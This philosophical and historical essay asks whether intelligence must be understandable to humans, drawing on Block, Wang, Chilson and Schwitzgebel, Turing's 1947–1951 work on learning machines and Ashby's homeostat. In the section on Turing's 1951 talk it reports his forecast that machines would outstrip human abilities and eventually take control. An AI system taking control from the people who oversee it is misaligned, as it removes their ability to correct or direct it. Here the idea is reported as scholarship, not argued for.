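# Must intelligence be understandable? Machine intelligence beyond human comprehension, from Turing to the present

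## What it would mean to require that intelligence be understandable

The comprehensibility requirement is the claim that a process counts as intelligence only if humans can understand it. The claim matters now because most current artificial intelligence consists of learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training or search rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. The engineers who build such a system can inspect every number inside it but often cannot follow how those numbers lead to a particular answer. A system is opaque to people who cannot follow how it works, even if they can inspect every part of it. If the requirement is right, a system that must remain opaque to everyone is not intelligent, however well it plays chess or proves theorems.

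People often confuse this claim about the word "intelligence" with a scientific claim, that a theory of intelligence must be one people can understand, and a practical one, that nobody should rely on an opaque machine. A person can accept any one of the three and reject the other two. The director of a weather service may use an opaque forecasting program because its forecasts are accurate, but refuse to call it intelligent because nobody can follow how it works. A doctor may think a diagnostic program more intelligent than any colleague, but still think hospitals should not act on its advice until someone can check its reasoning. A psychologist may call both programs intelligent and trust them, but deny that a list of the numbers inside them is a theory of anything.

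The psychologist has a good case. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. Weinberg asks how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in the mountain of tape it would produce. Even a complete record of the molecules would not yet be a theory of the water. But Humphreys, a philosopher of science, also thinks that computing has pushed humans away from the centre of the search for knowledge. People now have to evaluate scientific methods that exceed their own abilities, a situation he calls the "anthropocentric predicament". While humans and machines do science together, their theories and models must partly suit human readers, but in a fully automated science they would not have to. The claim about science therefore looks sound for science as people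 practise it, and less sound for every possible science.

The computer scientist Pei Wang comes close to defending the claim about the word in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*. He argues against the idea of a superintelligence too far above people for them to comprehend. If intelligence consists of certain principles, something like laws of thought, then anyone who builds an intelligent machine has understood those principles well enough to put them into a computer. The machine may outdo its makers at many problems, but it remains comprehensible because it follows principles they already know. Wang thinks beings whose principles lay completely beyond human comprehension would be better called "artificial gods", and he sees no use in discussing them.

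One weak point is the assumption that a builder must first understand the principles. Evolution produced human brains without any understanding of them, and training might produce an intelligent machine in a similar way. Wang also grants that the argument fails if intelligence is defined as the set of problems a system can solve, because machines may well become more intelligent than people in that sense.

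### Performance and process

A performance definition defines intelligence by what a system can do, regardless of what goes on inside it. For example, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments through the use of information. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's formal definition is also a performance definition. A process definition defines intelligence by how a system arrives at what it does.

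Wang has a notation that makes the difference easy to see. He describes a human *H* and a computer *C* by three sequences each: percepts *P* (what comes in), internal states *S*, and actions *A* (what goes out). A definition by human-like behaviour requires only that

*P*<sub>C</sub> ≈ *P*<sub>H</sub> and *A*<sub>C</sub> ≈ *A*<sub>H</sub>.

A definition by brain-like structure adds the condition *S*<sub>C</sub> ≈ *S*<sub>H</sub>. But process definitions need not mention humans. Wang's own defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". It requires a system to attempt to adapt, but not to succeed, so a system that adjusts sensibly to its past still qualifies if it then does worse because the future turns out differently.

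Under a performance definition, intelligence does not have to be understandable, because a system's inner workings have no bearing on whether it is intelligent. Anyone who wants to argue that intelligence must be understandable therefore needs a process definition. But accepting a process definition does not commit someone to that view.

The philosopher Ned Block stated the process view most sharply in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He defines psychologism as the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not at all. Block's main example is an imaginary machine that looks up all its replies in a stored list. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that this machine's linguistic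 behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

Even if Block is right, his doctrine only rules out at least one kind of process, and doesn't specify one that every intelligent being must have. He asks his readers to imagine Martians who trade with humans, write for their journals and enjoy their films. Psychologists from the two planets compare notes and find that the mechanisms underlying their minds differ, as if two teams of engineers had made different design choices. One team might have built a mind that draws inferences directly from English sentences, and the other a mind that first translates each sentence into an artificial language with a clearer logical form. Block writes that it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians are not intelligent.

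Block's psychologists understand the Martians. But if they had failed because Martian thought had too many parts for a human to keep track of, it is hard to see why that would have made the Martians less intelligent. Block thinks intelligence requires a certain kind of process, even though he cannot fully describe it. He says that his list-searching machine lacks a certain "richness" of information processing, perhaps to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, and he wishes he could say more about it.

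The process view does create a practical difficulty. If intelligence depends on what happens inside a machine, a judge who knows nothing about the inside cannot be sure whether the machine is intelligent. But this limits only the judge's evidence. The comprehensibility requirement needs the further assumption that a machine is not intelligent if nobody can tell whether it is, and psychologism does not support that assumption.

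### Four things to understand about a learned system

Like "intelligence", the word "understand" needs a careful definition. A person may or may not understand a system's learning rule, what the system learned, why it produced a particular output, and whether that output is correct.

Suppose a junk mail filter has three weights, which are numbers that set how much each feature of a message counts. The features are the word "prize", a link, and a sender in the user's address book. The filter adds up the weights of the features present and flags the message as junk if the total is above zero. All the weights start at zero. After each mistake, the learning rule changes the weight of every feature present in the message, adding 1 if the filter missed a junk message and subtracting 1 if it flagged a good one.

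Suppose the user trains it on three messages:

- A stranger sends junk containing "prize" and a link. The total is 0, so the filter misses it, and the weights for "prize" and for a link both rise to 1.
- A friend sends a good message with a link. The total is 1, so the filter wrongly flags it. The weight for a link falls back to 0 and the weight for a known sender falls to −1.
- A friend sends a good message about a prize. The total is 1 − 1 = 0, and the filter rightly lets it through.

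A second pass through the same messages produces no errors, so the training ends with the weights 1, 0 and −1.

The user can understand the learning rule and the learned result, which amounts to flagging any message from a stranger that mentions a prize. She can also understand why the filter gives a particular output. Suppose a school secretary whose address she does not have writes to say that the user's daughter has won a prize. The total is 1 because the message contains the word and nothing offsets it, so the filter flags the message. The output is wrong, but she has to read the message to find that out, since studying the rule and the weights would not show it.

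If the filter instead has ten billion weights, the learning rule may still be short: shift each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error on the training messages, and repeat. But a person who read one weight a second would need more than three hundred years to read them all, and would probably know little more at the end about what the filter treats as junk. The reason for a single output is in the arithmetic, and a computer could print every step, but nobody could take in the printout. Experiments give part of the reason. For instance, the user can delete the word "prize" and see whether the label changes. She can still check whether the output is correct by reading the message. Checking a result is called verification, and here she can do it without understanding how the filter reached its answer.

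The effect of requiring that intelligence be understandable depends on what people must understand. Nearly every learned system, including the largest, passes if people need only understand the learning rule, but hardly any large system passes if they must understand what it has learned. Wang's argument about principles supports only the weaker requirement, and his own reasoning program, NARS, shows how the two differ. NARS follows rules that he can state, but when a user repeats a task, it may take a different path to a different result because its experience has changed.

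### Kinds of opacity

Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), distinguished three sources of opacity in machine learning. A company or a state may keep its system secret. The people affected may lack the training to read code. Or the system may work at such a scale, and use mathematics so unlike ordinary human reasoning, that even an expert with full access cannot follow it. Disclosure can remedy secrecy and education can remedy a lack of training, but neither helps much with the third source. Only this third source could bear on what intelligence is, because publishing a program's code or teaching people to read it does not change how intelligent the program is.

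Humphreys gave a more formal definition, with computer simulations in mind. A process is epistemically opaque to a person *X* at a time *t* if *X* does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at *t*. Roughly, these are the elements that bear on whether the result of the process is justified. Which elements are relevant can vary with the person. For example, one mathematician needs to see a step of a proof that another finds too trivial to write down. A process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to *X* if *X*'s nature makes it impossible for *X* to know all the relevant elements. Humphreys thinks that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, because the computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce.

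Both versions cause problems for the comprehensibility requirement. If ordinary opacity disqualifies a machine, the machine could become intelligent when someone worked out how it functions, without any change in the machine itself. If only essential opacity disqualifies it, its intelligence depends on the limits of human memory and attention, and a species with better memory would count more machines as intelligent. A defender could accept this and say that "intelligent", like "legible", describes a relation between a thing and whoever is trying to understand it. That position is consistent, but it differs from what most people mean when they call someone intelligent.

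The human brain is also opaque, both to its owner and to neuroscientists, yet everyone counts it as the standard case of intelligence. Wang holds that a definition of intelligence is unacceptable if it does not apply to a normal human being, and a definition that required intelligence to be understood already would fail that test. Anyone defending the requirement has to rely on the hope that people will one day understand brains.

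None of this affects the claim about practice. Humphreys notes that philosophers have long disputed whether the user of a scientific instrument must know what happens between input and output to know that the display is accurate. That dispute is about when to believe an instrument, and no one in it has to assume that instruments think.

### The AI effect

People also do the opposite and stop calling a process intelligent once someone has explained it. This is one form of what commentators call the AI effect. Weizenbaum (1966) described it at the start of *ELIZA*, his paper on a program that held typed conversations in the manner of a psychotherapist. He wrote that once a program's inner workings are explained plainly enough, "its magic crumbles away". The observer then decides that he could have written the program himself, and moves it from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios.

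Weizenbaum wanted this to happen to ELIZA. The program looks for a keyword, splits the sentence according to a template, and fits the pieces into a stock reply. Given "It seems that you hate me", it keeps "hate", the word between "you" and "me", and replies "What makes you think I hate you". Alan Turing had remarked in 1948 that judgements of intelligence depend partly on the observer.

The other form of the AI effect follows success, whether or not anyone can explain how the system works. Chilson and Schwitzgebel repeat a quip attributed to John McCarthy, a founder of the field: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." Wang traces the pattern to a definition of AI as getting computers to solve problems that only the human mind can solve. Under that definition, each problem drops out of the field as soon as a computer solves it.

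It is sometimes fair to stop calling a program intelligent once it has been explained. ELIZA turned out to use a small set of templates, and Block calls it "totally without intelligence" because of that particular process. Someone who objected to every process with an explanation would have to say that humans would no longer be intelligent once neuroscience had fully explained the brain. If that person also required intelligence to be understandable, they would have almost nothing left to call intelligent except processes that people could understand but have not yet understood.

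### Strange intelligence

Both habits use human observers as the standard for judging a machine. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue against the related practice of ranking machines on a single scale with human intelligence partway up. They think the human mark keeps moving, as it did when machines mastered chess, and that it is vague, because someone has to decide how much each ability counts. One set of weightings might give a system a score of 3.56, and an equally plausible set would give a very different score. They also see no principled reason to prefer the tasks that humans happen to be good at.

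Chilson and Schwitzgebel replace the scale with a distinction between familiar and strange intelligence. An intelligence is outwardly familiar if it acts as people do in tasks that need intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same cognitive mechanisms. Both are matters of degree. A dog's intelligence, for example, is in most respects more familiar to people than an octopus's. They argue that AI is the strangest intelligence humans have met so far, and they expect people to have great difficulty understanding and measuring it. On this view, we should expect very different kinds of mind to be opaque to each other, so a system's opacity is not evidence that it lacks a mind.

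Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main test case is the adversarial example, an image altered so slightly that people see no difference, but an image classifier mislabels it. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues concluded in 2015 that classifiers do not learn the true underlying concepts and have built a "Potemkin village" that works only on natural data. But in experiments published in 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers respond consistently to image features that humans cannot see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel side with Ilyas and compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

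The experiments show that the errors are not random, but they don't show that the classifier is intelligent. A metal detector also responds consistently to something people cannot see. The case for calling such a system intelligent has to come from the range of goals it can achieve, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition implies. Block would object to that definition, because his list-searching machine also uses information to reach a goal. The argument against a single scale of intelligence does not refute the comprehensibility requirement either, since a person could agree that intelligence has many dimensions and still insist that humans be able to understand each of them.

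Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that sceptics cannot infer from a bizarre failure on one task that a system lacks general intelligence, and that enthusiasts cannot infer from a high IQ score that it has the broad abilities that might go with such a score in a person. Chilson and Schwitzgebel do not say how many odd failures should count against a system, and on their account anyone who did would have to choose arbitrarily which tasks matter.

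## Turing's learning machines, 1947 to 1951

On 20 February 1947 the British mathematician Alan Turing lectured in London on the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), a computer he had designed at the National Physical Laboratory but which had not yet been built. He spent most of the lecture on storage, binary arithmetic and punched cards, and turned to intelligence near the end. Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, calls it the earliest known public lecture to mention computer intelligence.

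Turing observed that people then gave computing machines only jobs they had worked out in detail, so that the user "fully understands what in principle is going on all the time". He asked whether it always had to be so. The ACE would keep its instructions in the same memory as its numbers, so a program could change its own instructions. After such a program had run for some time, the instructions might have "altered out of all recognition" while the machine still did useful calculations, perhaps the same ones as before but more efficiently. Turing compared the machine to a pupil who had learnt much from his master and added much more by his own work. In that case, he felt "obliged to regard the machine as showing intelligence".

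In this example the machine improves while its makers lose track of it. Turing's remarks on chess suggest that he cared about the improvement. In 1947 he thought it would probably be easy to write instructions that let the ACE beat an average player, but he "would not consider such a victory very significant", because he wanted a machine that could learn from experience.

Turing also thought that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." For ordinary calculations, he wanted programs for the ACE to keep testing equations that ought to hold and to stop when one failed, and he wanted mathematicians to prove limits on the size of the errors. He did not say how anyone would check a machine that had rewritten its own instructions, although the same tests on its results would still work.

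Turing also foresaw that the programmers, whom he called the machine's masters, might fear for their jobs and hide their methods behind "well chosen gibberish". A candid colleague could explain those methods, but instructions that the machine had altered would puzzle even the masters.

### Training by pleasure and pain

Later in 1947 Turing took a year's leave in Cambridge to study, among other things, whether a machine could learn by experience. He wrote up his results in the summer of 1948 in a report called "Intelligent Machinery". Sir Charles Darwin, the director of the laboratory, called it a "schoolboy's essay", and Turing never published it.

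The report introduces unorganised machines, which are built largely at random and have no particular purpose until someone trains them. The simplest kind, the A-type, is a network of identical units. Each unit receives signals from two others picked at random and sends out a 0 only if both signals are 1. In a B-type, each connection contains a small circuit that can pass the signal on or block it. Turing thought the cortex of a human infant was also an unorganised machine, "which can be organised by suitable interfering training".

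The machine he trained was of another kind, the P-type. Its behaviour depends on a table that lists what it does in each situation it can be in, and at the start much of the table is blank. Training fills it in:

1. When the machine reaches a situation for which the table has no entry, it chooses at random, acts on the choice and records it as a tentative entry.
2. When the trainer sends a pain signal, the machine cancels all its tentative entries.
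3. When the trainer sends a pleasure signal, all the tentative entries become permanent.

Suppose a trainer wants a small P-type machine to ring a bell in situation 1. The machine happens to flash a lamp instead, moves to situation 2, and flashes the lamp again. The trainer sends pain, which erases both entries, though she objected only to the first. On the next attempt, the machine rings the bell in situation 1 and does nothing in situation 2. She sends pleasure, which makes both entries permanent. She meant to reward the bell, but she has also fixed what the machine does in situation 2, perhaps without knowing that situation 2 exists.

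This trainer fully understands the learning rule and knows which behaviour she rewarded, but she does not know what else is now in the table. Turing later pointed out that a teacher who can only reward and punish conveys no more information than the number of rewards and punishments. If she sends 500 signals to a machine with 10,000 entries, she has in effect answered 500 yes-or-no questions, and most of the entries are set by chance.

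As the trainer in his own experiment, Turing knew a good deal more. He had no electronic computer, so he worked the machine by hand as what he called a "paper machine", a person following rules with pencil and paper. He managed to turn it into a universal machine, one that can carry out any computation if it has the right program. But first he found out how it worked. He applied pain continuously, so that no choice could become fixed, and watched the machine's actions for thousands of steps until he could tell from them which situation it was in. Once he had reconstructed the table, he decided how to fill the gaps. He then let the machine move through its situations while he punished wrong choices and rewarded right ones. He also punished irrelevant choices, in case the machine got stuck in a loop of situations that did not matter.

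So Turing knew which table he wanted before he started teaching the machine. He found this a little disappointing, because nobody teaches a child that way, and in 1950 he called the method "too unorthodox" for the experiment to count as a real success. The experiment showed that a teacher can use pleasure and pain signals to write a chosen table into a machine, but not that a teacher who doesn't know the table can produce anything intelligent, which remained a forecast.

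The report gives a reason to expect that some learners will follow rules nobody can state. Through long experience, people learning irregular verbs come to apply very complicated rules "without being able to enunciate them at all". In *Turing and the Integration of Human and Machine Intelligence*, the philosopher Sterrett points to this passage and to Turing's suspicion that P-type machines behave similarly because their memory units are scattered at random. She also stresses how much human company he thought a learner needed. He wrote that a man isolated from other people develops no intellectual power, and he had said in 1947 that a machine must have contact with human beings so that it could adapt itself to their standards. People could then judge such a machine's behaviour by their own standards, even if they could not follow how the machine produced it.

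### "Our own state of mind and training"

Turing called the last part of the 1948 report "Intelligence as an emotional concept". He wrote that how far we regard something as behaving intelligently depends on "our own state of mind and training" as much as on the thing itself. If we can explain or predict its behaviour, or if it seems to have little underlying plan, we feel little temptation to see intelligence in it. One person might therefore consider an object intelligent while another does not, because the second "would have found out the rules of its behaviour".

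He proposed a small experiment to go with this, in which a rather poor chess player plays against another person and against a paper machine without knowing which is which. Turing had tried something like it, and reported that the player might find it quite difficult to tell them apart. The choice of a poor player matters because someone who knew the machine's rules could work out its next move and would not be fooled for long.

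### The paper in *Mind*

This chess match grew into the imitation game, now known as the Turing test, which Turing described in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, published in the philosophical journal *Mind* in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to decide which is the machine. In defining what counts as a machine, Turing wanted to allow for one that works but "whose manner of operation cannot be satisfactorily described by its constructors", because their method was largely experimental.

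This clearly rejects the idea that the maker must understand the machine, but Turing made the point in passing and did not rely on it. He also wanted to permit every kind of engineering and to exclude "men born in the usual manner". He could not find a definition that did all this, since biologists might one day grow a complete man from a single skin cell, so he admitted only digital computers. A digital computer follows a table of instructions that somebody can write down, so the restriction might seem to exclude machines that nobody can describe.

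The paper's last section, on learning, returns to such machines. Turing suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it. The teacher, he wrote, will often be "very largely ignorant" of what happens inside the machine, though he may be able to predict some of his pupil's behaviour. Turing expected this to apply most strongly late in the education of a machine that began from a well-tried design. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer wants "a clear mental picture of the state of the machine" at each moment, and gets one only with a struggle. Turing wrote that intelligent behaviour presumably departs from the "completely disciplined behaviour" of ordinary computing, but only slightly, so that the machine does not behave at random or go round in pointless loops.

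This is puzzling if read literally, since a computer that learns follows its instructions as exactly as one that adds up a payroll. Turing asked how the rules of a machine can change if they are supposed to describe how it will react whatever happens to it. He answered that learning changes only lesser rules, "claiming only an ephemeral validity", and suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. In the junk mail filter, likewise, the learning rule stays fixed while the weights change. The intelligent machine departs from the programmer's picture of each step, though every step still follows from the fixed rules.

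Turing was willing to accept opacity if education produced it, but he did not recommend the teacher's ignorance for its own sake or say that it makes the pupil intelligent. He also considered a child machine with a complete system of logic built in, whose store would hold statements a teacher could read, such as "Everything that teacher says is true". He left open whether this machine or a much simpler one would be better.

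### One long number for another

The 1950 paper also contains a small demonstration of how little an observer can learn from behaviour. Turing used it to answer the argument that people cannot be machines because no set of rules covers everything a person should do. He replied that people might still be subject to laws of behaviour, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak", and that failing to find such laws does not show that there are none.

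To prove the point, Turing supposed that observers could always find the laws if they existed. They should then be able to learn to predict any digital computer by watching it for a reasonable time, "say a thousand years". But Turing had put a small program on the computer at Manchester University, using only 1,000 units of storage, that took a sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs to predict the result for an untried number.

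There are about 10<sup>16</sup> numbers to try. At two seconds each, an observer could try some sixteen billion of them in a thousand years, or about one in 600,000, and trying them all would take more than 600 million years. An observer might spot a pattern much sooner, and Turing, who had spent the war breaking German naval ciphers, knew that people sometimes do. His experience gives his dare some weight, although he did not publish the program for others to test.

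The program was opaque only to people who had to treat it as a black box, studying only its inputs and outputs. Turing had written it, and anyone with a copy of the instructions could have worked out the replies by hand. By contrast, the engineers of a large learned system can see everything inside it and still cannot follow it. The Manchester program also shows that rules nobody can guess are not enough to make a machine intelligent. No one would call it intelligent, because its answers look random, which according to the 1948 report is the other case in which people see no intelligence.

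### Lovelace and Jefferson

The best-known objection that Turing answered came from Ada Lovelace, who in 1842 described the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never completed. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had not ruled out machines that learn, but had only lacked evidence that would lead her to expect them. He also answered critics who said that a machine can never surprise us, replying that machines often surprised him. He admitted that this was partly because he did his calculations hurriedly and carelessly, and he expected critics to credit the surprise to Turing's own mind rather than to the machine. But he thought their objection rested on the mistaken assumption, especially common among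 philosophers and mathematicians, that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences.

Turing gave a better reply in a BBC radio talk, "Can Digital Computers Think?", in May 1951. He agreed that a machine can do only what we order it to do, but said we need not know what the orders will lead to. He compared this to planting a seed: "The plant comes up whether one understands or not." If a program did something interesting that its author had not anticipated, Turing was inclined to say that the machine had originated something.

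The comparison with a seed shows that people can bring about results they do not understand, but not that the results are original, because a roulette wheel also produces results nobody anticipated. Turing's argument for originality depends mostly on his condition that the result be interesting, and he did not define "interesting". Arthur Samuel, who wrote a program that learned to play checkers, later defended a version of Lovelace's objection.

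For Lovelace, a machine originates nothing because its makers know how to order everything it does. Yet under the comprehensibility requirement, a machine is intelligent only if its makers can understand what it does. Anyone who held both views, and thought that intelligence involves originating something, could never call a machine intelligent.

Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, objected on other grounds in a 1949 lecture. He said he would not agree that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet or compose a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had done so. He called it "an easy contrivance" to make a machine signal pleasure at its successes without feeling it.

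Turing replied that, taken to the extreme, this view means that the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine, and that the same holds for other people. We instead follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He imagined an oral examination on a sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine answers that it would not scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", and the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. When he objects that Christmas is a winter's day, it replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine an easy contrivance if it could keep giving answers like these.

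Jefferson was defending a process definition of thinking, since he required the sonnet to come from feelings. He did not require anyone to understand how the feelings arise, and as a brain surgeon he presumably knew that no one could explain this in people. Turing's reply works as a point about evidence, because we do credit each other with thought based on conversation, but it does not refute Jefferson's claim about what thinking is. Turing accepted that consciousness was mysterious, but denied that the mystery had to be solved before we could answer whether machines can think.

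Turing also noticed that people who say a machine will never do a certain thing are not much impressed when someone describes a method by which it could. They assume that any such method must be mechanical, and so they think it "really rather base". Weizenbaum described this reaction, now called the AI effect, sixteen years later in his paper on ELIZA.

### Behaviour or the beholder

Many readers have taken Turing for a behaviourist who defined intelligence as success in the imitation game. Block called this an especially influential behaviourist definition, and Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges called it an operational one. If they are right, Turing defined intelligence by performance, and it follows directly that intelligence need not be understandable.

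Copeland, in his introduction to Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, argues that Turing offered a "criterion" for thinking, never a definition. Turing conceded that a machine might do something that deserved to be called thinking but was so different from human thinking that the machine would fail the imitation game. On this reading, a machine can think without passing, though passing is enough to show that it thinks. Copeland uses this to answer Block's objection about a machine that looks up its replies, which Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had already raised in 1956. Such a machine is possible in principle, but nobody could store a table that large or search it in time, and Turing was making a claim about machines in the actual world.

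Copeland's reading still doesn't support the requirement that intelligence be understandable. If passing the test is enough, an opaque machine that passes is intelligent. Turing also allowed for thinking very different from ours, an idea close to what Chilson and Schwitzgebel now call strange intelligence.

The 1948 remarks suggest another reading, in which the observer's response is part of what intelligence is. On one common view of colour, to be red is, roughly, to look red to people with normal sight in daylight. Similarly, a machine would be intelligent if it seemed so to an average interrogator under fair conditions. This would explain why Turing tested whether a machine could fool someone, which is an odd way to measure behaviour. It also fits his rule that the machine be hidden from view, and his 1952 remark that the interrogator "should not be expert about machines".

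On this reading, whether a machine is intelligent depends partly on people, as the comprehensibility requirement holds, but their understanding of how it works counts, if anything, against calling it intelligent. In a radio discussion with Jefferson and others in January 1952, Turing said that as soon as people can see cause and effect working themselves out in the brain, they regard it as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work". He said one might therefore be tempted to define thinking as "those mental processes that we don't understand". Making a thinking machine would then mean making one that does interesting things without our quite understanding how.

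As a definition, this would reverse the comprehensibility requirement. It would be no more plausible than that requirement, for the same reason that the AI effect is implausible. Turing spoke only of a temptation, and a passage in his 1950 paper suggests that he resisted it. When we can explain a mental operation mechanically, he wrote, we say that it is not the real mind and strip it off like the skin of an onion. If we keep stripping, we may reach a skin with nothing in it. He concluded that in that case "the whole mind is mechanical", not that there would be no mind. He admitted that the comparison was not a convincing argument.

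More cautiously, "emotional" can be read as meaning that people's feelings bias their judgement. The 1948 remarks would then be about the psychology of observers, not the nature of intelligence. Turing's reference to an average interrogator still favours the other interpretation, because he would have had no reason to say who the interrogator should be if intelligence depended on each observer separately. But none of these readings makes a machine's intelligence depend on whether anyone can explain it.

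### What the machines were trying to say

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme made in Manchester, Turing made the teacher's ignorance a rule of the experiment. The schoolmaster would be "forbidden any detailed knowledge of the inner workings" of the machine. Turing wanted to prevent cheating, because someone could easily arrange the lessons to build up a structure planned in advance, which he thought was "almost on a par with having a man inside the machine". A mechanic could keep the machine running and return it to an earlier state if he suspected a fault, but could take no part in the teaching.

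By this standard the training of the P-type machine in 1948 was a gross form of cheating, since Turing had decided on the table beforehand. If the schoolmaster does not know how the machine works, he cannot have put the right structure into it, so whatever it learns is its own. But Turing meant the rule only to test the mechanic's good faith, and said that nobody would adopt it while still experimenting.

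The machine would be far easier to inspect than a P-type. It would keep a chronological list of every statement and every move in its games, and "indexes of experiences" for finding similar occasions in the past. To make a choice, it would look up what it had done before and whether the outcome was good or bad. At first it might simply do whatever had the most votes in its favour. The schoolmaster would have two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. Late in its education, the machine might devise its own indexes and work out a better rule for weighing the votes. A mechanic could then still print out the list, but he might no longer know why the machine consulted one part of it and not another.

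Turing then assumed, for the sake of argument, that such machines were possible. He expected intellectuals to oppose them for fear of losing their jobs, but thought this fear was probably mistaken. There would be plenty to do in "trying to understand what the machines were trying to say", and in keeping one's own intelligence up to the standard they set. Copeland notes that the words about understanding are a handwritten addition to the typist's copy, marked as coming from Turing's own typescript. Turing thought the machines would not die, could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, and would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He said we should have to expect them to take control at some stage.

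Turing assumed that people would struggle to follow the machines because the machines were more intelligent. If intelligence had to be understandable, that difficulty would instead be a reason to doubt that the machines were intelligent. Turing was speaking of what the machines said, not how they worked, and a person can understand one without the other. A student may struggle with a lecture and eventually understand it without thinking about the lecturer's neurons. Mathematicians working through machine-found proofs in 2026 have much the same job as Turing's intellectuals.

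## Ashby's homeostat and Lem's black boxes

Turing's P-type machine existed only on paper. In 1948, the year Turing wrote it up, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described a working machine, the homeostat, that also changed its own behaviour when things went badly.

The homeostat has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sends the other three a current that grows as its magnet swings away from the centre, and this current pushes on their magnets. One component sets the current's direction and another sets its strength. With some settings, all four magnets come to rest in the centre and return there when pushed. With others, a small push grows until the magnets swing to the ends of their range.

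Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, explains how the machine gets from a bad setting to a good one. Each unit has a stepping switch that can set the direction and strength of the currents. When the unit's magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes and the switch moves to its next position. The switch keeps moving at regular intervals until the magnet returns.

Each switch has 25 positions, so the four together have 390,625 combinations. The switches step through their positions in order, but Ashby took the values at those positions from a published table of random numbers. He did not know which combinations would work. Where the machine stopped also depended on the switches' starting positions and on what the operator did to the magnets.

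Ashby could have worked out how the homeostat reached its result. A short set of equations describes how the four magnets behave under any one combination of switch settings, and he could read the switch positions once the machine had settled. He could not foresee the result only in the sense that no one knows the answer to a long sum before doing it, so the homeostat was far less opaque than a large learned system.

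The machine coped with changes that Ashby had not planned for when he built it. In one test, he joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together. The magnets ran out of control, the switches moved, and the machine settled again. When he removed the fibre, the machine became unstable, so the new setting worked only with the fibre in place.

Ashby compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot. If a mechanic connects an ordinary autopilot to the ailerons the wrong way round, it makes every roll worse and never corrects the error. A homeostat in its place would also make the roll worse at first, but then its switches would change the connection, possibly many times, until they reached one that kept the aircraft level.

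Ashby also trained the machine by punishment. He pushed the first magnet and wanted the second to move the opposite way. Whenever the second magnet moved the same way, he forced the third to an extreme position, which set the switches moving. After two punishments the second magnet moved as he wanted, and it did so in two further tests. The punishment resembles Turing's pain signal, but the machine had no pleasure signal and kept whatever setting it had when the punishment stopped.

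### Intelligence as selection

In 1952 Ashby also published *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* The question recalls an old argument for the existence of God, which assumes that nothing can show more design than its maker put into it. According to the introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of Ashby's collected papers, his answer was that a machine that can use information from its own experience can end up with more design than its designer supplied, because its surroundings supply the rest. The glass fibre is a small example, since the machine's final setting fitted a fibre that Ashby had not known about when he designed it.

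In this answer, Ashby partly agreed with Lovelace, who thought a machine could originate nothing. He accepted that the extra design has to come from somewhere, but denied that it has to come from a person.

In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), which the same chapter reprints, Ashby turned the idea into a plan. He thought humans had built a civilisation that they did not understand and that nobody was clever enough to manage. But a workman with a thousand-horsepower machine has about ten thousand times the power of his own muscles, and Ashby saw no reason why brain-workers should not have something similar. The same ratio would give them an IQ of a million. That figure means little, because IQ scores compare people with one another and can't be multiplied like horsepower, but the plan does not depend on it.

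Ashby began by arguing that answers are everywhere. If each turn of a colliding molecule to the left or right counts as a binary digit, the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air encode cos<sup>2</sup>*x* + sin<sup>2</sup>*x* = 1 more than a hundred thousand times a second. A child who doodles the same equation isn't a mathematician, because he will just as readily doodle that the sum equals 2. When he learns some mathematics, he stops writing the wrong versions. Ashby concluded that intelligence consists of selecting the right answer from the possible ones.

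He then argued that selection can be amplified, as power can. A stoker lifts coal into a furnace, and the burning coal supplies most of the power that turns the factory's wheels. Similarly, a person can make a small selection that starts a larger one. Suppose a man knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, and tells his secretary to telephone Green. His choice is a selection of one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. She has to find Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of log<sub>2</sub> 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits.

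The intelligence-amplifier would work like the homeostat, but on problems such as running an economy. The user states conditions, for example fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week, and at least £500 a year for every family. The machine keeps changing things until all of these hold, then stops. The user only needs to check that the conditions hold, and does not need to understand how the machine met them.

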